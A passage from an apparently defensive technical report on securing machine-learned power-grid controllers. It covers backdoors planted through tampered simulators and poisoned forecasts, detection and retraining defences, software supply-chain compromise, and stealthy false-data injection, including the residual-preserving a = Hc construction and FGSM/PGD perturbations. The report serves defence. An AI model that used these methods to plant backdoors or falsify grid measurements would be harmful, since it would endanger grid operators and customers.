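The proofs assume that acting at random is never optimal. More exactly, if a policy does no better than random choice in some state, some other policy must do better in every state. This assumption can fail, for instance when two routes to a destination are equally long and it makes no difference if the policy picks between them at random. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the results will probably still hold in such cases, as long as the policy can later reach a state where acting at random is harmful. Power grids should easily meet that condition, since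 random switching would eventually overload something.

Real training seldom finds an optimal policy, so the theorems don't guarantee that the attack will work in practice. But they suggest that better training is no defence, because a policy closer to the optimum is also closer to what the attacker wants.

### Results on simulated bodies, games and robots

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on four Atari games, two robots and three standard tasks with simulated bodies. The table gives averages over five training runs, all measured in simulation.

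| Task | Attack success | Score with backdoor | Score of clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (simulated body) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (simulated body) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (simulated body) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q*bert (game) | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger (game) | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman (game) | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout (game) | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |
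| Intersection (robot) | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter (robot) | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

For the simulated bodies, the trigger appeared in 1% of training steps, and the attacker's target action made the body fall over or stop moving. An attempt counted as successful if every part of the policy's action came within 0.2 of that target. The scores broadly support the claim of stealth. The Half Cheetah policy scored about 6% lower with the backdoor, but that is close to the ordinary variation between training runs, and an owner with no clean policy to compare it with would have no reason to be suspicious.

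Two details weaken these results. The trigger was an artificial flag the researchers added to the state, and such a flag is easier to learn than a pattern in real sensor readings. The 1% figure also excludes the steps with random actions, which added another 2% on Half Cheetah but only 0.2% to 0.3% on the other two bodies.

On Hopper, the attack still had an 87% success rate with the trigger in only 0.25% of steps. With a different training algorithm, TD3, the success rate on the three bodies rose to 99.5–100%, which fits the suggestion that better training won't help the owner.

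In the games, the trigger was a pattern that appeared in the corner of the screen in 0.3% of steps. Older attacks with full access to the rewards did about as well in the games. They did much worse on the simulated bodies, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them from games, so the comparison may be unfair.

The researchers then moved the policies onto real robots and put a small object in view as the trigger. The Intersection robot normally waits for another robot to cross, but with the trigger in view it drove forward and crashed into the other robot. The Waiter robot carries a ball on a plate, and the trigger made it spin into a wall and drop the ball. These demonstrations show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to hardware, but they give no success rate for the physical robots.

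### When the attacker controls only some of the sensors

A controller usually combines several kinds of measurement, and an attacker may be able to influence only one. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on a small wheeled robot with a camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with a laser. The attacker could put a printed patch on the floor, where the camera would see it, but couldn't affect the LiDAR readings.

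Three older attacks succeeded in only 21% to 57% of physical trials, while the new attack succeeded in 83.5%. The new attack trains the policy on many slightly different triggers and concentrates on the training steps that influence the policy most. Without the trigger, the robot reached its goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. With a single fixed patch instead of the varied triggers, the attack's success rate fell to 43.4%. Sensors that the attacker can't reach are therefore a real obstacle, but an attacker can overcome much of it by varying the trigger during training.

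Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data. But their method also adds its own objective to the policy's training, which an attacker can't do by altering data alone. The 83.5% figure is better read as what an attacker with some control over the training program might achieve. An attacker who could only alter data would probably do worse.

### The closest test on a power grid

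None of these experiments involved a power grid or an industrial process. They used games, robots and simulated bodies.

In the closest grid test, *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts a backdoor into a forecasting model rather than a reinforcement-learning policy. The model predicts quantities such as the next day's solar output, and a conventional optimisation program uses the forecast to decide how to run the network. As with a backdoored policy, poisoned training data eventually leads to bad orders to the equipment.

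The researchers simulated distribution networks with 13 to 123 buses. In the voltage-control task, an average of 0.12% of voltages fell outside the 0.95 to 1.05 band with a clean forecasting model, compared with 0.80% when the backdoor was triggered. On clean inputs, the backdoored model forecast almost as well as a clean one, with a squared error of 0.050 against 0.046 on the 33-bus network. Two standard anomaly detectors did no better than guessing at finding the poisoned data. Checks for physical impossibilities, such as solar power at night, caught traces of older attacks but almost none of this one.

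The damage can be uneven. In one case that combined voltage control with batteries and electric cars, the false forecast overstated solar power. The transformer and capacitor settings that control voltage didn't change, but the batteries failed to charge in advance, so in the evening the operator had to buy expensive power and interrupt car charging. Without the option to interrupt charging, the optimisation program could find no workable plan.

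### What would carry over to a grid simulator

The basic attack should carry over to grid controllers, because it needs no knowledge of the task and works wherever random actions lead to bad results. An attacker who tampered with a grid simulator that many companies use could also harm many of them at once.

A policy may not learn the attacker's action as easily. It has to find that action by trial and error during training before it can learn to favour it. Rathbun and colleagues found that attackers tended to need to tamper with more steps in tasks with a larger range of actions, and a substation can have tens of thousands of possible arrangements. A small voltage controller might therefore be an easier target than a policy that rearranges a whole network.

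The attacker also needs a way to activate the trigger. Anyone can put an object in front of a robot's camera, but a grid controller receives its measurements from field devices, and falsifying them requires a second break-in during operation. A backdoor is more useful if outsiders can change the measurements legitimately, as the car does in the traffic example. On a power line, a customer with a large controllable load can shift the local voltage. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) covers a related possibility in theory, where the trigger is a change in how the physical system itself behaves.

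Operating rules would also change the risk. Under RL2Grid's rule of leaving a lightly loaded grid alone, a backdoored policy could act only when the grid was already under strain, which is also when a bad switching order would do the most harm.

Tampering with a simulator should be easier to detect for a grid than for a robot. Robot simulators commonly add random disturbances to observations and actions to prepare policies for the real world, and Rathbun and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide the tampering among them. A power-flow calculation has no such randomness, since the same loads, generation and switch positions always give the same flows. An order that the simulator didn't carry out should therefore leave a detectable mismatch. The attacker might still hide some tampering among the random line failures that grid simulators include.

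### Inspecting the simulator

Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators whose code the owner can examine, though they accept that this isn't infallible. A reviewer should look for any place where the simulator can replace the action it received or change a measurement after calculating it, and should check code described as adding realistic noise especially closely. The review offers little protection if the code run in training differs from the code the reviewer read.

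Code review also works badly when the simulator is a trained model. *TrojanWorld* (2026) studies backdoors in agents that train on a learned model of the world. The physics of such a simulator is encoded in a neural network's weights, which a reviewer can't read any more easily than the policy's weights.

An independently built second simulator gives a stronger check. The owner records the training run and recalculates a random sample of its steps in the second simulator, using the same starting state and command for each. If 1% of steps contain tampering, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing all of it (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a rate of 0.25%, the owner would need about 1,200 steps for the same assurance. The sample should come from the actual training run, because a malicious simulator could produce correct results whenever someone tests it.

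This check depends on the two simulators being independent. If both use the same power-flow library, the same tampering may affect both. They will also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different transformer models, so the owner has to set a tolerance loose enough that false alarms don't hide real tampering. For a grid, this is probably still the best way to check a simulator, and it costs little compared with the damage a backdoor could do.

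Field records allow a similar comparison with the real process. They would quickly expose the false 0.01 in the earlier example. After an order of 2 Mvar, they would show the voltage rising by 0.04, while the simulator predicted 0.02. Field records are less useful for finding a backdoor, because real measurements contain noise and operators' records include few of the strange or dangerous actions that a policy tries during training. The attacker may also have poisoned the records themselves.

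The owner can recalculate rewards, which are single numbers, so checking them is a good defence against older attacks that altered reward values. The check misses the attack through the simulator because every reward in that attack is correct.

### Repairing or retraining the policy

The safest remedy for a suspect policy is to discard it and train a new one from scratch, with a simulator and data that the owner has reason to trust. Training in the same tampered simulator would plant the backdoor again. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) reports that a related attack, which tampers with a component of the training software, remained effective against every defence based on retraining or fine-tuning.

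Training the old policy further takes less compute but is unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor without removing it. In Yu and colleagues' tests with the trigger present, retraining raised a backdoored policy's score from 33 to 309 in Breakout, where normal play scored 445, but only from 2.1 to 3.0 in Pong, where normal play scored 16.9. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that rewarding language-model agents for finishing tasks made them better at the tasks but left the backdoor in place. This is to be expected, because a reward can't discourage behaviour that never appears in training, or that doesn't lower the score when it does.

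Some defences try to identify the trigger and then train the policy to ignore it. SHINE, the best of these in Yu and colleagues' tests, fully restored normal performance against standard attacks but recovered only about 72% of it against an attack designed to keep rewards looking normal. SHINE took nearly seven hours, which hardly matters for a controller that may run for years.

### Cleaning the inputs and watching the outputs

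Input sanitising tries to remove the trigger from the measurements without changing the policy. *Recover Triggered States* (2023) does this by restoring the original state. Another method keeps only the patterns found in clean observations. It has a mathematical guarantee, but in Yu and colleagues' tests it cut normal performance in Breakout from 445 to 212. The problem would be worse for a grid controller, because a real fault also produces measurements unlike those of normal operation, and a filter that removes unfamiliar patterns could hide an emergency.

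Yu and colleagues' own defence monitors the policy's outputs instead. It records how likely a clean policy is to choose each action and measures how far the running policy departs from those probabilities. After five consecutive suspicious steps, it begins replacing about half of the policy's actions with the usual action for that moment. In Breakout with the trigger present, this raised the score from 33 to 518. The defence also worked better than rival defences against attacks that kept rewards looking normal.

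These results come from games and simulated contests, and the method would need many changes before it suited a grid. Five steps take a fraction of a second in a game but 25 minutes in a control room that works in five-minute steps. A single bad switching order does its damage in the first step. The usual action for six in the evening may also be wrong on a day when a line has failed. Fixed limits on the controller's orders don't require a baseline of usual actions. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately avoid detection to future work.

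### When no clean environment exists

Many of these defences, including trigger reconstruction, input sanitising and output monitoring, rely on data or trial runs that the attacker hasn't touched. Rathbun and colleagues point out that an owner whose only simulator is the tampered one has neither. A baseline recorded in that simulator would include the trigger as part of normal operation. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) looks for safer actions by planning ahead while the controller runs, but planning also needs a model of the world, and a tampered model would give bad plans.

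The plant itself is the one environment that the simulator's developer can't alter. Trial and error there would be unsafe, but the owner can record the measurements and the policy's recommendations during a period of advisory operation, like the six months at Yokkaichi. This record gives the owner a clean baseline for how the policy behaves in real conditions, as long as nobody is tampering with the sensors at the time. It will have the least data on emergencies, because six months of normal service may not include one.

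## Protecting grid data, software and model files during development

Owners use the trusted records and second simulator to help detect a backdoor, and they keep both on development computers, where engineers often install new software and copy large files. These computers also hold information that would help someone attack the grid even if the learned controller never went into service.

### What the development computers hold

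To build a simulator for the voltage controller, engineers need a network model, which describes the lines and transformers and how they connect. They also need operating records, which show how load and voltage vary through the day, and protection settings, such as the voltage at which the relay disconnects the device, so that the policy can learn to stay away from that voltage. The development environment also holds the policy itself and the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that the training programs use to fetch the records and deliver finished policies.

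An attacker could use the network model to find the lines whose loss would do the most harm, and the protection settings to work out how far the voltage can move before a relay acts. The records show when the line has the least spare capacity. With a copy of the policy, the attacker can try false measurements on a private computer until one produces a harmful order, and the owner sees none of the failed attempts. Credentials may be more useful to the attacker than all these files together if they give access to the live system. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place lets attackers plan more precisely targeted damage.

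### Engineering data and process measurements

Stolen engineering data stays useful to an attacker for years, because the owner can't rearrange a substation in minutes the way they can replace a password. CISA includes network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and safety-related information in this category.

Individual process measurements, such as voltages, temperatures and flow rates, quickly lose their value, and CISA calls them ephemeral. But it warns that a model trained on these measurements may keep them in statistical form, where they could remain accessible for much longer and expose trade secrets or patterns of activity.

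It is unclear how much plant data someone could recover from a model. CISA gives no example of this, and the amount probably depends on the kind of model. Suppose engineers fit the one-line voltage rule to 10,000 readings. The rule contains a single fitted number, so nobody could recover the individual readings from it. But anyone who can run the rule can enter 0.96 and get 2 Mvar, then enter 0.98 and get 1 Mvar, and conclude that each Mvar moves this line's voltage by 0.02. This engineering data stays accurate for as long as the line keeps its present equipment.

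A neural network has many parameters, which can store details of its training data. A forecasting model trained on one factory's demand, for example, is meant to reproduce that factory's daily pattern. Stealing the original records from a development server would usually be easier than extracting them from a model, but the model is copied more widely, perhaps to a vendor's cloud or an unstaffed substation. The cautious course is to protect a model file as closely as the most sensitive data used to train it.

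CISA advises owners to keep training data under their own control, to know who can view or change it, and to find out whether a vendor handles it remotely, in the cloud or abroad. A foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders even when they conflict with the owner's interests. The simplest protection is to export only the data the work requires. A simulator may need a relay's trip voltage, but not its network address or password.

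### Exporting the records

Development of the voltage policy starts when someone copies a year of readings from the data historian. The first check is an access log. CISA recommends tracking outgoing data by equipment and by identity, so the owner can see who took which records. The log doesn't record why they took them, so an employee who exports the data for work and then sells it leaves the same entry as one who uses it only for work.

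A cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file, can help show whether a dataset has changed since export. If someone changes one reading from 0.96 to 0.97, the recalculated hash will almost certainly be different. The owner should calculate the hash at export and store it where the people who handle the dataset can't alter it, because an attacker who can change both can make them match.

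A hash can reveal only changes made after the owner calculated it. If the sensor was faulty or an intruder had already altered the historian's data, the hash will still match the false data. Cleaning the dataset also changes its hash, so engineers need to calculate a new one after each processing step and record what the step did.

### Installing software from outside

Training programs rely on packages that other people wrote, and those packages rely on other packages. Engineers can pin these dependencies by listing the exact version of each one, so that the computer doesn't automatically install a newer version. An attack in March 2026 showed that pinning is useful but has limits.

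The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that looks for known weaknesses in software. According to The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, on 19 March attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious release of Trivy. They also replaced the code behind 76 of 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy during automated builds. LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, used Trivy. The compromised scanner gave the attackers access to the credentials that LiteLLM's build system held for publishing new versions.

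On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM is normally downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. The malware stole credentials, and its targets included cloud passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other computers. Installing one of the two versions was enough to trigger the malware, as Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. In the other version, the malware ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the package.

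The discovery was partly luck. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) credits the firm FutureSearch, which noticed the malware because a bug made it copy itself until the machine ran out of memory. A code editor plug-in had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, without anyone at the firm choosing it for that task. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the company's own tools blocked both versions within seconds, though this claim also serves as advertising for those tools.

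Sonatype says the malicious versions were available for at least two hours, and Willison says a few hours. Sonatype puts LiteLLM's downloads at three million a day, which would mean about 250,000 downloads across all versions in two hours. Far fewer computers may have run the malware, since many users would have received an older, clean version.

An engineer who writes a voltage simulator may well use a code editor with plug-ins on a computer that also holds keys to the grid's records. However, none of these accounts mentions a grid operator among the victims, and LiteLLM is not a library for training controllers.

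Pinning LiteLLM to an earlier version would have kept the malware out, but pinning the Trivy component by its version label would not have worked, because the attackers changed the code the labels pointed to. A pin that includes the code's hash would have exposed the change, but a hash can't help if the code was already malicious when the engineer first pinned it.

An owner can also keep a local store of approved packages and admit new releases only after a few days, which would have kept out both bad versions of LiteLLM. With a local store, the training server could work without an internet connection, making it harder for malware to send out stolen keys. The waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, unless someone approves them early.

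### Training the policy again to check it

If an engineer repeats the training with the same data, code, settings and random numbers and gets an identical file, then nobody altered the first file after training. Repeating the training should be practical for a small policy. Getting an identical file is harder, because different processors or compilers may round numbers at different points in a calculation, and these tiny differences can grow over millions of training steps.

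Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured this problem in quantisation, a simpler process that compresses a finished model so that it runs on smaller computers. They examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild its files exactly. This result is less serious than it sounds because the file format has no place to record the software environment that produced the file.

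Liu and Tsai found two details missing from four collections whose publishers had otherwise disclosed their inputs: a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe for each part. With these details, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found that one compiler setting made every platform they tested produce the same file, with almost no loss of quality.

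When a model file cannot be rebuilt exactly, accepting a near match is risky. Liu and Tsai found that small changes scattered across up to 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical tests missed a carefully targeted change altogether.

Their models are much larger than a voltage policy, but the same question arises whenever a vendor compresses a policy to fit a small computer beside the equipment. The owner may have tested the original file but installed the compressed one. It makes sense to test the compressed version and record how the vendor made it.

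Repeating the training is no help against a tampered simulator, which would plant the same backdoor in both files.

### Signing the model file

A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, a successful check shows that the signature belongs to a known, trusted identity and that nobody has changed the model since that identity signed it.

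A signature proves the origin of a model or software package, but not that it behaves well. A supplier who trains a policy in a tampered simulator can sign the backdoored result with a valid key. The LiteLLM attackers published with the project's real credentials, so checking which account released the package would not have detected the attack. Liu and Tsai point out that the original developer's signature does not cover a compressed version of the file, and that a signature on the compressed version shows only who released it.

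Signing is still worthwhile because nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. In the Open Source Security Foundation's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training restarted from the altered copy, and the finished model was less accurate. He gives no names or dates, but the case shows why signing only the finished file is too late. The owner should also sign checkpoints and verify them before training resumes.

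Tools for signing models are fairly new. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free program that signs models of any size or format. A common specification followed, so people can write compatible tools in other programming languages. This matters for industrial devices, many of which may not run the Python software most AI developers use. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

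Verification is less advanced. As of July 2026, Maruseac said the main machine-learning frameworks might later check signatures automatically and refuse to load a model with a bad one. Until then, someone has to run the check or build it into the installation process. OpenSSF was also working on a second version that would combine a model's signature with other signed statements, such as that the model is a compressed form of another or that it achieved a certain test score. The group had not settled the file format.

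OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, which records signatures in a public log and doesn't require signers to manage long-lived keys. The log could reveal when a grid operator releases a new controller, which the operator might prefer to keep private. OpenSSF's specification also supports ordinary private keys, but the operator then has to protect them, preferably on a device that the training server can't reach.

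### Listing what went into the controller

When the LiteLLM news broke, a voltage controller's owner who had a software bill of materials could have searched it and found out within minutes whether the controller contained either bad version. The bill of materials might not include the engineer's editor plug-in or the scanner that checked the code, because neither is part of the finished product. Owners therefore need a separate inventory of development tools.

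Government guidance on these lists changed twice in 2026. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of elements for AI systems. For each model, the set includes the producer, the version, a hash and the earlier models it was derived from. For each dataset, it includes a hash, the origin of the data and how it was processed. On 29 July, CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the general list for all software, including AI software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a hash for each component and a signature by the list's author.

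Both documents are voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. In the United States, WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* alerted water utilities to the AI list. These utilities increasingly use or consider AI tools and need to know what the tools depend on.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 fields in the G7 list and argue that a list of optional items can't serve as a baseline. They also consider some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Two common file formats can already carry this kind of information and some companies sell tools that produce it, but Friedman and Leiserson describe practical use as being at an early stage. A buyer who asks only for "an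 AI bill of materials" could receive almost anything, so the request should name the fields.

The G7 list has no separate entry for the simulator or the reward, which together determine most of what a learned controller's policy learns. The working group considered an entry for a system's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because safety rules may cover this in some countries. An owner should add all three, along with the random seeds and software versions needed to repeat the training.

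A complete list would also help the owner find which policies were trained on bad data. Suppose an investigation finds that an intruder altered one substation's records for six months. If every policy's list names its datasets by hash, the owner can find all the policies trained on those records. OpenSSF hopes to automate such searches with a tool called GUAC, but this depends on developers signing each dataset and recording how it was made, which few do today.

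The G7 group itself says that a bill of materials is not enough to secure a supply chain. A supplier can leave a component off the list, and a correctly listed component can still be malicious.

### Building a test environment that can't reach the live system

CISA recommends testing first on dedicated equipment, where rough models allow quick trials, and then running more realistic tests. These include hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real control device runs against a simulated process. The control policy should move to the live system only after enough of this testing.

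The later tests are useful only if the test system closely resembles the live one, with the same software versions and communication protocols. The quickest way to do that is to copy the live configuration, but the copy may include working passwords and the addresses of real equipment. If an engineer then tests the 2 Mvar limit by repeatedly sending the largest permitted order, and the configuration still contains the real device's address, the orders will reach the device through any route the network provides. They would change the voltage on a customer's supply by 0.04, even though nobody has attacked the system.

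Sharing credentials between the test and live systems defeats their isolation, even if no cable connects them. Malware like that used in the LiteLLM attack could steal a login key from an internet-connected test server and send it to the attacker. If the same key opens the live system's remote-access gateway, the attacker can log in from anywhere without going through the test network.

A network route between the test and live systems is a risk even when their credentials differ, because an intruder on the test server may find a weakness in a live device that can be exploited without a password. The route may also be indirect, through a backup server or a vendor's maintenance connection that serves both systems.

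The test system needs its own addresses, accounts and keys, and the live system should reject those accounts and keys. Live data can enter the test system through a one-way transfer, and finished control policies should leave it only through an inspected handover. The owner should test the separation by trying to contact a live device from the test network and trying a test password on the live gateway. Both attempts should fail, and staff should repeat them after each network change.

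CISA advises against exposing production data in test systems, so engineers can remove names and locations from the data while keeping the electrical behaviour. Someone who knows the region may still recognise a network from its shape. Synthetic data reduces that risk, but CISA warns against depending on it, and the rare emergencies that matter most for testing are the hardest to imitate.

### Installing the finished policy

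At the last handover, someone carries the approved file into the control network. The receiving computer should check the file's signature and compare its hash with the one from the final test. A match shows that this is the file that passed, but the check can miss a change to the settings used with the policy.

Suppose the sensor reports kilovolts, and a separate settings file gives the line's nominal voltage as 20 kV. Someone could change that entry to 20.8 kV without altering the policy weights the supplier signed. The controller would then treat a healthy 20 kV as 0.96 of nominal and order about 2 Mvar more, raising the true voltage to about 1.04 of the correct nominal value.

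OpenSSF's tools can sign a whole directory, so one signature can cover both the weights and the settings. But settings such as nominal voltage may differ between sites, and the supplier can't sign values that the owner enters later. So the owner has to sign each site's settings separately and have someone check them against the equipment before the policy starts.

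## False measurements fed to a controller in operation

A policy can pass every check on its file and settings and still give a harmful order, because it relies entirely on its measurements. Suppose the true voltage is 1.03 and an intruder lowers the reading by 0.06, to 0.97. The policy orders (1.00 − 0.97) / 0.02 = 1.5 Mvar more, which would be correct for a line at 0.97. The added reactive power raises the true voltage by 0.03 to 1.06, above the limit of 1.05.

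If the intruder keeps subtracting 0.06, the reading is now 1.00 while the true voltage is 1.06, so the operator sees no problem and the policy makes no further change. The 2 Mvar limit doesn't help because the order was within it, and a runtime shield that used the same reading would also allow the order. The policy settles the true voltage at 1.00 − d when the reading has a constant error of d, so on this line only an error larger than 0.05 takes the voltage out of its band.

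Replacing true measurements with false ones in this way is called false data injection. It also works on conventional controllers, and the same reading would mislead a hand-written version of the voltage formula. A neural network has the further weakness that it may react strongly to errors much smaller than 0.06.

### Why the usual test can miss false readings

Control centres normally check their readings against one another. A program called a state estimator takes readings from many meters and works out the grid conditions that fit them best. The standard model is

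z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the state of the grid (typically the voltages at its connection points), H is a matrix that converts a state into the readings it should produce, and e is the meters' ordinary error. The estimator finds the state x̂ that best explains the readings, usually by least squares, and then calculates the residual

r = z − Hx̂

which is the part of the readings that the estimate leaves unexplained. A large residual suggests a faulty meter, so the program raises an alarm when the size of r passes a threshold.

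Suppose three sensors measure the voltage at our one point and read 1.029, 1.030 and 1.031. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average, 1.030. The residuals are −0.001, 0 and 0.001. If an intruder lowers only the third reading by 0.06, the average falls to 1.010 and the residuals become 0.019, 0.020 and −0.039, which a threshold of 0.01 would catch. But if the intruder lowers all three readings by 0.06, the average falls to 0.970 and the residuals do not change.

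The same thing happens on a grid of any size. Let c be the error that the attacker wants in the estimated state, and let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r.

The false readings match those that accurate meters would give if the state were x + c, where x is the true state and c is the error the attacker introduces. The attack therefore leaves the residual (the difference between the readings and the values predicted from the estimated state) unchanged, so a stricter threshold does not help detect it.

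The result is exact only for a linear model. Real power-flow equations are nonlinear, so a false vector built from H leaves some extra residual, which grows with c. Researchers therefore usually limit the size of the false readings they test. Tjhay and colleagues set the limit at 10%, following earlier work that found state estimation with the full nonlinear equations couldn't detect changes up to that size. That figure is a convenient assumption and may not hold for a particular grid.

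### What the attacker has to know and reach

To build a = Hc, the attacker needs H, which depends on the lines, the transformers and the current switch positions. The network model on a development computer supplies most of this information, but it goes out of date when operators switch a line in or out of service. A false vector built from the old H then leaves a residual that the test may catch.

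The attacker must also control every meter whose entry in Hc is nonzero. Most meters depend only on conditions nearby, so a false voltage at one point requires changes only to the meters around that point. If the attacker leaves even one of these meters unchanged, the residual can rise.

The owner can use the same algebra to choose which meters to protect. If every nonzero c would change at least one protected meter's reading, no hidden attack of this form exists. This requires at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns in the state, which is one in the three-sensor example and perhaps hundreds on a large grid.

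Many controllers read a sensor directly, without a state estimator, and attacking them takes less knowledge. Mohamed and Kundur (2023), in *On the Use of Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker against the conventional frequency control of a simulated microgrid (a small local grid) modelled on one in rural Ontario. The attacker started with no knowledge of the system and could observe only its frequency. It learned to trip the relay that protects the generator by falsifying the frequency measurement. The attacker needed a simulation to practise on, but the researchers found that it could adapt to microgrids with different characteristics.

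### Small changes aimed at a neural network

An attack on the state estimator requires a model of the grid, whereas an attack on a neural network exploits the policy's own sensitivity to its inputs. Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, express this sensitivity as

Δa ≈ J(o) δ

where o is the true observation, δ is the small error added to it, Δa is the resulting change in the policy's action and J(o) is the matrix of slopes at that observation. For the voltage formula, the slope is −50 everywhere, so an error of +0.01 always lowers the order by 0.5 Mvar. In a neural network, the slopes vary from one observation to the next, and some can be very large.

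Having many inputs also helps the attacker. In a policy with 100 inputs, an error of 0.01 in any one of them might shift the order by 0.01 Mvar. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.1 Mvar. An attacker who knows the slopes can choose the sign of each error so that they all push the order the same way, for a total of 1 Mvar. A test with random noise would therefore underestimate the effect of such an attack by a factor of about ten.

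The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input by the maximum permitted amount in a single step, using the slope of the attacker's objective with respect to each input to decide whether to raise or lower it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the slopes after each one, and cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit.

An attacker with a stolen copy of the policy can calculate the slopes directly (a "white-box" attack). One who can only send trial inputs to the policy and watch its orders can estimate the slopes by changing one input slightly at a time. One who has only a record of past measurements and orders can train an imitation of the policy and use the imitation's slopes instead. In every case, the attacker also needs a way to change the measurements that reach the real controller.

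### Attacks on voltage control and switching

In 2021, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* tested policies that regulate voltage by setting the output of generators and batteries. The attacker could change the readings by up to 5% and send the policy trial inputs, but couldn't see its weights. The paper compared the policies with a model predictive controller, a conventional controller that plans its actions using an explicit model of the grid. The table gives average rewards on a simulated 39-bus grid, and rewards closer to zero are better. A2C, like PPO, is a standard training algorithm.

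| Controller | True readings | Random errors | Optimised false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive controller | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Policy trained with PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Policy trained with A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The scores vary widely between test cases. The PPO policy did better with random errors than with true readings, which is surely chance. But the damage from optimised readings is much larger than this variation. The pattern was the same on a six-bus grid, where PPO's score fell from −0.13 to −5.91 while the conventional controller's barely changed. In one 24-hour test, the false readings kept a line overloaded for more than eight hours.

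The same researchers attacked a policy that keeps a grid running by switching lines and rearranging substations. Its average reward fell from 202 to 169 when its readings contained random errors, and to 42 when the errors were optimised. The policy was weak even with true readings, keeping the grid running for only about 18 steps on average. Each set of false readings took less than half a second to find, which is easily fast enough to attack a controller that acts every five minutes.

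In a newer experiment, the attacker had a full copy of the policy. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a policy to set inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour on a simulated network with 123 buses. With true readings, the network had 650 voltage violations over the whole test, or about one every two hours. FGSM raised the total to 3,000 and PGD to 5,437. But FGSM lowered the policy's reward further, from −7.1 to −23.3, compared with −20.0 for PGD, even though PGD is generally considered the stronger method. An owner who measured only the reward would have misjudged which attack caused more voltage violations.

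The attacker in this experiment could change voltage readings by up to 0.1. If that is per unit, like the voltages themselves, it is as wide as the band from 0.95 to 1.05, and errors that large would mislead even the one-line formula. The experiment shows what someone with a copy of the policy and control of the sensors could do, but it isn't good evidence that tiny errors are enough.

### Attacks on a learned battery controller

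*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) looked more closely at how small the errors could be. Its policies charged and discharged one building's battery in CityLearn, a simulator that uses real measurements from homes in California. Scores are relative to the building without a learned controller, so a score of 0.88 for electricity consumption is a 12% saving.

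The first attacks changed about 99% of the policy's actions but raised consumption only from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.93, because most of the new actions were nearly as good as the old ones, such as charging slightly faster than was ideal. Counting changed actions would therefore have greatly exaggerated the harm. An attack designed to cause the worst possible action each time raised consumption to 3.27, but it had to change the temperature readings by several degrees at every step, which anyone who looked at them would have noticed.

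The study's own attack aims to make the policy discharge the battery when it should charge, and charge when it should discharge. It reversed 95.7% of decisions by a policy that could choose any charging rate, compared with 27% for an ordinary attack with the same limit on errors. Consumption rose to 1.24, which is worse than having no learned controller. When the policy was restricted to 20 fixed charging rates, the attack reversed only 26.1% of decisions and consumption reached 0.96.

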